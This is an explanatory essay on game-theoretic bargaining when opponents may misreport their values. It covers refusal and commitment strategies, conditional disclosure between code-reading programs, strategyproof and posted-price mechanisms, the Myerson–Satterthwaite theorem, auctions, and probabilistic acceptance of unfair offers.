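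In this example, the seller does worse by refusing to deal with silent buyers than by being suspicious of them, whatever share of buyers have no proof. If all the silent buyers bought at half their average value, she would make as much money from them as if they had all disclosed, so if she is only suspicious, she loses just the sales to those who can't afford that price. If she refuses to deal with silent buyers, she loses the sales to everyone without proof, including those who would have paid the most.

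### When is it worth refusing?

She has more reason to refuse if she can't adjust the deal to her suspicions. Suppose she has agreed to apply the Nash solution to whatever the two sides declare, and the possible deals are again A, B and C. Honesty gives each side 6, while the big lie leads to deal C, which is worth 9 to the liar and 1 to her.

The Nash solution never selects a deal that the honest side likes less than no deal. Even if she knew that the opponent was telling the big lie, refusing would lower her utility by 1. She benefits from routinely refusing only if doing so leads opponents to disclose.

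Even a moderate chance that she will refuse can be enough to make the opponent disclose. Disclosing gives him 6. If he hides his utility function and lies, he gets 9 if she gives in and 0 if she refuses, so he should disclose if he thinks there is more than a one-third chance that she will refuse. The mild lie would give him only 7.5 if she gives in, so any chance of refusal above 20% would be enough. But that lie leaves her with 2.5, so she would lose more by refusing than she would after the bigger lie.

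She has to weigh this against the honest opponents she will turn away. Suppose that a share $h$ of opponents are honest but can't prove it, and that the rest will tell the big lie unless her policy makes them disclose. If she trades with everyone, she gets 6 from the honest ones and 1 from the liars. If she refuses to deal with opaque opponents, she gets 6 from the would-be liars and nothing from the others. Refusal is better if

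$$6(1-h) > 6h + (1-h)$$

which means that $h$ must be below 5/11, or about 45%. She might do better still by offering opaque opponents a limited trade that a liar can't exploit.

### Making the threat believable

The opponent knows that she would rather have 1 than nothing, so he may not believe that she will refuse. Schelling discussed this problem in 1956, arguing that a bargainer who wants to make a threat "must commit himself to a conditional choice", as *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) recounts. Here she must commit to refusing if the opponent hides his utility function and to trading fairly if he shows it. If she would refuse him either way, he has no reason to disclose.

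She could use the same trick as Schelling's house buyer and sign a contract with a third party to pay a penalty if she trades with an opaque opponent. If the penalty lowers her payoff by 2, deal C leaves her with −1, so she would prefer to walk away. She could also send a program whose code the opponent can read, so he can see it will refuse.

Without such a commitment, she could build a reputation by publicly refusing opaque opponents. She loses 1 each time she refuses someone who would have told the big lie, but gains 5 from each later opponent who discloses instead of lying. If she values each deal at 0.9 times the one before, she could refuse as many as 17 opponents in a row and still come out ahead, as long as everyone after that disclosed.

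Reputation can in principle do almost as much as a binding commitment. *Trust and Betrayals* (2020) analyses a seller who deals with buyers repeatedly and can't commit to treating them well. If the buyers think she might be someone who gives up almost nothing by treating them well, a patient seller can get nearly as much in her best equilibrium as she would with a commitment. But she may do worse in other equilibria. A bargainer who makes only one deal also has no future reputation to protect.

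### Opponents with somewhere else to go

The threat is also weaker if the opponent can trade with someone who doesn't ask for proof. Suppose he wants only one deal and would have to spend 0.5 to find each new partner. If one in five partners would trade with him without proof, he would expect to approach five of them and spend 2.5. He could then lie and get 9, leaving him with 6.5 after the search. He would get only 6 by disclosing to the bargainer he has already met, so he leaves.

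If only one partner in ten is that trusting, the search costs him 5 on average and leaves him with 4, so he discloses. Her policy therefore works better when others share it. But each of them may be tempted to drop it, because trading with opponents whom everyone else refuses still brings in 1 per deal.

Her threat would be more believable if she had other partners herself. If finding an opponent willing to disclose reduced her payoff by 0.5, she would expect 5.5 from moving on. She would prefer that to the 1 she would get from an exploited deal, so she wouldn't need to make any commitment.

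An opponent might also commit to never disclosing. If she thinks his decision is already final, insisting on disclosure can't help her. He will either disclose anyway, in which case she gets 6 whether or not she insisted, or keep his utility function hidden, in which case insisting loses her 1. Her policy works only on people who take it into account when they decide. So an opponent has a reason to decide before he learns her policy, and to make sure she knows he has. If they both commit without waiting to see what the other does, they could end up with no deal.

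He could also agree to disclose only if she goes first, but if he is lying, he could then use what she discloses to exploit her. He faces the same danger if he goes first, since she could refuse to honour the Nash solution and demand everything he would be willing to give up. Both might be happy to disclose if each could be sure the other would do the same and then keep to the deal.

### Disclosing only to those who disclose

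DiGiovanni and Clifton propose a way to do this for agents that can read each other's code. Each player submits a device, such as a computer program, that decides whether to disclose the player's type and how to act. Both decisions can depend on the other players' devices, so a player can use a device that discloses her type only to players whose devices disclose theirs and keep to the agreed deal, and that punishes everyone else.

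This would prevent the war. Country 2 opens its bases to inspectors only if country 1 has committed to leave the weak point alone and offer a share equal to country 2's chance of winning. A strong country 2 then gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, and a weak one gets 0.3 instead of 0.2. Country 1 gets 0.46 on average instead of 0.44. All of them gain because they avoid the losses of a war.

Conditional disclosure would also help the buyer at 60 and the seller at 40 who failed to trade when they made sealed offers. They could show each other their values and trade at 50.

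In another example, two firms compete for a prize by spending money they can't get back, and the one that spends more wins. The prize is worth between 0 and 1 to each firm, with every value equally likely. In one equilibrium, neither firm discloses how much it values the prize, and a firm that values it at 0.8 spends 0.32 and expects to gain 0.32. With conditional disclosure, the firm that values the prize less could spend nothing, and the other could win by spending a tiny amount. A firm that values the prize at 0.8 would then expect to gain almost 0.64.

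### Which deals are possible

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem, which is game theorists' name for a result that describes the many outcomes players can sustain by threatening to punish each other. A set of payoffs is possible in equilibrium if it meets two conditions, and no other set is:

- The players could produce these payoffs if they all knew each other's types and acted together.
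- Each player, knowing only their own type, expects at least as much as they could get if the others punished them without disclosing their own types.

To see why these conditions are enough, suppose everyone submits the same kind of device. The devices recognise each other, disclose their owners' types and carry out the agreed deal. If one player submits a different device, the others punish him instead of disclosing their owners' types to him. By the second condition, he can't expect to gain from this. He can't gain by pretending to be a different type either, because the theorem assumes that nobody can fake a disclosure.

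Françoise Forges had proved a similar theorem in 2013 for players who can make commitments but can't prove their types. In her version, an agreement also has to give every player a reason to report their type honestly. The agreement between the two countries doesn't do this, because a weak country 2 would claim to be strong to get 0.7 instead of 0.3.

Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes studied devices that can prove their owners' types but disclose them to everyone. A cheat then also learns the types of the players who have to punish him, which makes them easier to exploit. If their types are kept from him, they can punish him more harshly, so the players can sustain more agreements.

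### A program that checks the other program

The simplest such device is as fragile as Tennenholtz's programs, because it recognises only exact copies of itself. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore designed a program that runs the other players' programs to find out what they would do. It keeps to the agreed deal if the others disclose to it and also keep to the deal, and otherwise punishes them.

DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt Oesterheld's method for the prisoner's dilemma to stop two such programs from running each other forever. Each time the programs run each other, the simulation goes one level deeper. At each level, the programs have a small probability $\varepsilon$ of going ahead without the usual checks. All the programs at that level read the same random number, so they do this together.

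Disclosure complicates this because a program can't carry out its part of a deal that depends on the other player's type until it has that information. The chain of simulations is therefore sure to end only when the random numbers make the programs go ahead at two levels in a row. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this takes about 10,000 levels on average. Each program can start two more at the next level, so a computer would have to reuse earlier results to finish in a reasonable time.

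The occasional lack of checks gives a cheat a small chance to escape punishment. He can do so only if the programs go ahead without checking at one of the first two levels, which happens about 2% of the time when $\varepsilon = 0.01$. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that no player can expect to gain more than

$$\delta = u\left((1-\varepsilon)^{-2} - 1\right)$$

by switching to another program, where $u$ is the most that any player could get in the game. If $u$ is 10, the limit is about 0.2. Increasing $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 would shorten the chain to about 110 levels but raise the limit to about 2.3.

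The program can also disclose its owner's type to a cheat by accident. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the chance is about 1% per attempt, which may be acceptable for a single deal. But a cheat who could keep trying under new names would have an even chance of learning the owner's utility function after 69 attempts.

### Copies in a box

Reading a program's code may reveal what its owner values before the program decides whether to disclose it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that a player could keep its private information in a separate part of the program and show only the code that makes decisions. This wouldn't work for an agent whose values and decision-making are mixed together in the same network.

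They also suggest putting a copy of each agent in a secure box. The copies can read each other's full code but can't act outside the box. The copies work out what each agent's program would do and whether it would disclose its type, then report only these results to the original agents. If a copy tries to send out anything that another agent's program has refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents.

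The box doesn't need a mediator who decides what is fair, but both sides have to trust that it is secure. Even a permitted report can reveal a secret. If the copies report that the two sides should trade at 50, halfway between their values, a seller whose value is 40 can work out that the buyer's is 60. This does no harm if the deal is final, but the seller could use the information the next time they bargain.

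### What conditional disclosure takes for granted

Conditional disclosure gives an opponent a reason to show his utility function, but doesn't help him prove that the function is real. The theorem assumes that he can't disclose a false one. If he could train a network to show false preferences, or submit code he doesn't intend to run, both players' programs might carry out the deal perfectly and still give him the outcome he lied to get. An honest opponent who can't prove his values would get the same punishment as one who refuses to.

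The players also need to understand each other's commitments. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the necessary transparency and ability to commit at the time of writing. They think developers might have to coordinate in advance, because agents trained separately may not be able to tell what another neural network has committed to.

Two agents that disclose everything to each other can still fail to reach a deal if they disagree about which bargaining rule is fair. In the tariff example, with the country's true utility function known to both sides, the Nash solution was a tariff of 0.33 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution was about 0.38. If the European Union's program accepts only the first and the country's program accepts only the second, each will treat the other as a cheat and they will not reach a deal.

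## Which trades are safe with an opponent whose values stay hidden?

A bargainer who refuses to deal with opponents whose values are hidden gives up everything she could have gained from them. In *Lying in negotiations*, Armstrong mentions the milder option of offering them only trades that a liar can't exploit. By his theorem, a liar gets whichever admissible outcome he likes best, so a rule is safe if he would get the same outcome by being honest. Game theorists call such a rule strategyproof.

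### Tossing a coin for the decision

Armstrong's example is random dictatorship, in which a coin toss decides who chooses the outcome. The opponent has no reason to lie, because he picks his favourite deal if he wins the toss and nothing he says matters if he loses.

With deals A, B and C, she would choose A and he would choose C. Each gets 9 half the time and 1 otherwise, for an average of 5. That is less than the 6 each would get from B if both were honest, but much more than the 1 she would get under the big lie.

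The coin toss is also better than refusal at getting opponents to disclose. An opponent who can prove his values discloses them because he gets 6 by doing so and 5 by hiding them. Her threat is believable because she would rather toss a coin than trust him. Suppose again that a share $h$ of opponents are honest but can't prove it, while the rest would lie if they could. She gets 5 from the first group and 6 from the second, averaging $6-h$. Refusing opaque opponents would give her $6(1-h)$, which is never better, and trusting everyone would give her $1+5h$, which is better only if $h$ is above 5/6.

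However, a dictator can do a lot of harm. If another deal were worth 9.1 to him and −20 to her, he would choose it. She should therefore keep the right to refuse after he has chosen. But neither of them should be able to rule out deals in advance, because he could then claim that A and B were unacceptable and get C no matter who won the toss.

### Limiting the choice to two outcomes

Gibbard (1977) proved in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* that when people's rankings of the options determine each option's chance of winning, every strategyproof rule is a lottery over simpler rules. Each simpler rule either depends on only one person's ranking or has only two possible outcomes. Armstrong thought that only variants of random dictatorship were strategyproof, but Gibbard had already described rules with two possible outcomes, which are a different kind.

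In one of Gibbard's examples, people draw two options from a hat and vote between them. Anyone who votes for the option he likes less can only hurt himself. Gibbard used this rule in a footnote to answer Richard Zeckhauser, who had made much the same claim as Armstrong.

It even does slightly better than random dictatorship with deals A, B and C. The two sides rank the deals in opposite orders, so they disagree about every pair and have to toss a coin. Each deal then has a one-third chance of being chosen, so each side's expected value is 5.33.

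She could do better still by proposing B and going ahead only if both accept it. The only possible outcomes are B and no deal, so neither can gain by lying, and both get 6. But she has to pick B without relying on what he tells her. If she proposes something he likes less than no deal, they both get nothing.

Another safe method is for her to write a list of deals and let him choose one. If she lists every deal or lottery worth at least 6 to her, he will choose B, his favourite on the list. She doesn't need to know his values to protect herself, though she might ask for too much and lose the deal. He also has to accept her writing the list.

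Gibbard showed that, with at least three options, a strategyproof rule that never picks an option everyone ranks below another must be a random dictatorship. Such a rule can still waste possible gains, as in the coin toss between A and C, where both sides would rather have B than the toss. If a strategyproof rule must also never pick a lottery when everyone would prefer a different one, the same person has to decide every time.

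His theorem covers only rules based on rankings without ties, but Armstrong's bargainers declare utility functions. According to Electowiki's *Gibbard's theorem*, later work by Gibbard and by Hylland extended such results to procedures that involve chance and don't rely on rankings.

### Posting a price

A buyer and seller can fix a price in advance, then trade at that price if both agree and not trade otherwise. If the price in the opening sale is fixed at 70, the buyer gains nothing by saying "60", because his answer can't lower the price.

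Hagerty and Rogerson (1987) showed in *Robust Trading Mechanisms* that posted prices are essentially the only trading rules under which both sides have a dominant strategy. If the buyer could lower the price by declaring a lower value and still get the good, he would do so. The seller would likewise exaggerate if that raised the price. As *Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (2026) explains, the price therefore can't depend on either side's value, provided the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.

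The price can still be random. Suppose a computer draws a price between 0 and 100, with every price equally likely, and the two sides trade only if it falls between their stated values. If the buyer at 100 and the seller at 40 state their true values, they trade 60% of the time, at an average price of 70. Splitting the difference would give the same price, but now lying doesn't help. If the buyer says "60", the average price falls to 50, but he gets the good only 20% of the time, so his expected gain falls from 18 to 10.

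Hagerty and Rogerson's result depends on the buyer paying exactly what the seller receives. *Robust Trading Mechanisms with Budget Surplus and Partial Trade* (Schwartz and Wen, 2018) describes a rule that leaves some money over and still produces more gains on average than any posted price. *Multidimensional Bargaining and Posted Prices* (Hagen and Hernando-Veciana, 2021) proves a version of the original result for sales of several goods, under rules that don't use chance.

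A posted price also doesn't require either side to guess how the other thinks. Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, studied traders who reason only a few steps about what the other will do. If nobody can tell how many steps a trader takes, only random posted prices keep them all honest.

### Why no voluntary rule can capture every gain

At a price of 70, a buyer who values the item at 60 and a seller who values it at 40 won't trade, although both would gain from trading at 50. They might hope to avoid missing such trades by using a rule that doesn't have to make honesty a dominant strategy, only the best choice when the other side is honest too.

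Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that even this isn't enough to capture every gain from trade without an outside subsidy. Besides the conditions mentioned earlier, their theorem requires that each value can be anything within a continuous range and that the two ranges overlap.

The theorem covers haggling and sealed offers as well as procedures in which people report their values. If people shade their offers in some procedure, a mediator could instead ask for their true values and do the shading for them. They would have no reason to lie to the mediator, and the outcome would be the same. Economists call this the revelation principle, and it means that any limit on what can be achieved when people report honestly applies to every procedure.

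A mediator needs outside money to approve every worthwhile trade while giving neither side a reason to lie. The mediator could charge the buyer the lowest value he could have declared and still got the good, which is the seller's value. The seller would receive the highest value she could have declared and still made the sale, which is the buyer's value. Neither could then gain by lying. But in the opening sale the buyer would pay 40 and the seller would receive 100, so the mediator would have to add 60, the entire gain from the trade.

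Myerson and Satterthwaite calculated the smallest subsidy that would get a buyer and seller to reveal their values honestly and trade whenever the buyer values the item more. If both values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the subsidy averages 1/6. The average gain from those trades is also 1/6, so a third party would have to spend as much to get honest answers as the trades are worth.

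*Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade* (Kang and Vondrák, 2019) compares what the two sides can achieve in this example. The last row of the table adds the random price described above.

| How they trade | Average total gain | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both values known | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best equilibrium with private values | 9/64 | 84% |
| Posted price of 1/2 | 1/8 | 75% |
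| Random price from 0 to 1 | 1/12 | 50% |

At a posted price of 1/2, the buyer and seller trade a quarter of the time, when the seller's value is below 1/2 and the buyer's is above it. In those cases, the seller's value averages 1/4 and the buyer's averages 3/4, so their combined gain averages 1/2. Since they trade only a quarter of the time, their expected combined gain is 1/8.

Conditional disclosure escapes this limit, because the two sides then rely on proof instead of voluntary reports.

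### How much knowing the opponent's values could add

If values range from 0 to 100, the two sides gain an average total of 12.5 with a posted price and 16.7 with perfect knowledge of each other's values. They shouldn't pay more than 4.2 between them for that knowledge. If they would otherwise reach the best equilibrium with private values, that knowledge is worth only 2.6.

One side may gain more from learning the other's value than the two sides gain together. Suppose the seller can make a final offer. Her average profit is 8.3 if she doesn't know the buyer's value, but if she does, she can take the whole gain from trade, which averages 16.7. Of the 8.3 increase, only 4.2 comes from extra trades. The other 4.2 is what the buyer used to gain, so he has a good reason to keep his value hidden.

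Knowledge can be worth more when values aren't spread evenly, but if the two sides' values come from the same distribution, it can't do more than double the total gain from a well-chosen posted price. To see why, let $F(x)$ be the chance that a value is below $x$. We can find the average gain from every worthwhile trade by adding up $F(x)(1-F(x))$, the chance that $x$ lies between the two values, over all $x$. Now set the price at the median. For an $x$ above the median, the two sides capture this part of the gain if the buyer's value is above $x$ and the seller's is below the median, which has a chance of

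$$\tfrac12\,(1-F(x)) \;\ge\; \tfrac12\,F(x)(1-F(x))$$

The same argument works below the median, so they capture at least half of the total gains from trade. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) showed that a fixed price can also capture half of the gains when the seller's median is below the buyer's. Kang and Vondrák proved that the mean is the best price when both values come from the same distribution.

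When the two distributions are very different, a posted price can perform much worse. *Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade* cites a proof that a posted price cannot guarantee any fixed percentage of the gains in every case. A coin toss can help here too, if the winner makes a final offer that the other can accept or refuse. *A Geometric Analysis of Gains from Trade* (Hartline, 2025) gives a simple proof that this captures at least a quarter of the possible gains whatever the distributions are, and cites later work that raises the guarantee to about 37%. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (2026) shows that the best voluntary procedure guarantees exactly half.

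Even rough evidence can remove the problem. If the seller is sure that the buyer's value is at least 60, and the buyer is sure that the seller's is at most 50, they can set a price of 55 and always trade. The ranges no longer overlap, so the theorem doesn't apply. Myerson and Satterthwaite give another exception, in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A price of 2 then captures every gain from trade, although neither side knows the other's value.

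### Hiding one's own values

Armstrong's liar needs to know what the other side wants, so a seller can also protect herself by hiding how much she values the good. Suppose she and a buyer have agreed to trade at the midpoint of their reported values, and she will report hers honestly after he has committed to his. The good is worth 100 to him, and he thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100.

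If he declares $d$, they trade only if her value is below $d$, and his expected gain is

$$\frac{1}{100}\int_0^d \left(100-\frac{d+s}{2}\right)ds \;=\; d-\frac{3d^2}{400}$$

where $s$ is her value. His best lie is to say "67", which gives him 33.3 on average, compared with 25 if he is honest. If he knew her value, he could declare just above it and gain almost 50 on average. Hiding it therefore cuts his benefit from lying from 25 to 8.3. He also loses the deal a third of the time. If her value is 40, they trade at about 53.3 and she gains 13.3. That is less than the 30 she would get from an honest buyer, but much more than the 0.50 she would get from a liar who knew her value.

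The seller can do better by shading her own offer, as in Chatterjee and Samuelson's equilibrium. With a value of 40, she then gains 23.3. But a buyer with a value of 100 loses the deal if the seller's value is above 75, and a buyer with a value below 25 never trades. Overall, 44% of worthwhile trades fail, though most of these would have produced little gain.

Armstrong wondered how exploitable a bargaining rule would be if both sides hid their utilities. Myerson and Satterthwaite's result is fairly encouraging for this kind of sale. When values are spread evenly, no equilibrium of any voluntary procedure produces greater gains from trade than this equilibrium. But the same rule has other equilibria, including one where every seller asks for 100, every buyer offers 0, and they never trade, because nobody can do better by changing only their own offer.

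In Chatterjee and Samuelson's model, each side's offer depends on its own value and on what it believes about the other's. A negotiator's protection therefore weakens as her opponent learns about her value, for example by watching how she responds to different offers.

### Dealing with many people at once

A seller who can find several buyers doesn't need to know what any of them would pay. She can hold an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A buyer who values the good at 100 but bids 60 would still pay the same price if he won, but he would lose the good to anyone who bid 61.

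Suppose the good is worth nothing to the seller and each buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. With two buyers, the winner values the good at about 67 on average and pays about 33. With ten, the averages are about 91 and 82, so competition gets the seller most of what she could have charged if she had known the buyers' values.

In markets with many buyers and sellers, one person's lie hardly affects the price. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists several papers showing that the lost gains from trade shrink towards zero as the numbers on both sides grow. Kang and Vondrák show that posted prices also improve in larger markets, where the best price moves from the mean towards the median. Their main example is the dark pool, a private venue for trading shares, which often takes its price from the midpoint of the offers on a public exchange. Traders in the pool can only decide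 whether to trade at that price. Kang and Vondrák cite an estimate that dark pools handled about 15% of trading in American shares.

A large market doesn't help a seller if the buyers agree not to compete, or if nobody else can provide what she needs. For example, two countries that share a border can't invite others to bid for a treaty between them.

### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

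She may also be able to deter an unfair offer without always refusing it, as she could with the agent that insisted on $80. Suppose a fair deal would give each side 10, but he offers one that gives him 15 and her 4. If she accepts with probability just under 2/3, he gets slightly less than 10 on average, so he would have done better to offer the fair deal. She gets about 2.7 on average, whereas always refusing would leave her with nothing.

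Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* that a bargainer should accept an unfair deal only if the other side also does worse than it would have under a fair one. *Cooperative Oracles* develops a formal version in which each player has a set of outcomes that it doesn't regard as exploitation.

The principle can rescue deals between honest bargainers who disagree about fairness, like the two programs that insisted on different tariffs. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post discussed giving each side the utility that the other thinks is fair for it. The two programs could do this with a lottery that picks each tariff about half the time and no deal about 4% of the time. Neither side would gain by holding out for its own idea of fairness. But one commenter objected that each side could then lower the other's payoff without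 lowering its own, and might use this as a threat. Under Yudkowsky's version, a side that demands more loses at least a little.

All of these methods still require an estimate of the opponent's utility function. To choose the right probability, she has to know the ratio between his gains from the fair and unfair deals, each measured against no deal. He gets 6 from the fair deal, B, and 9 from the unfair deal, C, so she should accept C with a probability just under 6/9. If he convinces her that C is worth only 7 to him, she will accept it almost 6/7 of the time, and he will get about 7.7 on average. If she believes the big lie, she will think that C is the only possible deal and accept it every time.

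She can allow for uncertainty about his values by accepting less often. If her evidence shows only that C is between 1.2 and 1.8 times as good for him as B, accepting with a probability just under 1/1.8, or about 56%, will deter him wherever the true figure falls in that range. But she will also turn down more offers from people who honestly thought they were being fair.

Yudkowsky adds that a seller has to consider her opponent's costs and other opportunities. She might respond to a low offer for paperclips by selling the buyer only half as many as he wants. But if he can get the other half next door at the same low price, he has lost nothing by making the unfair offer.
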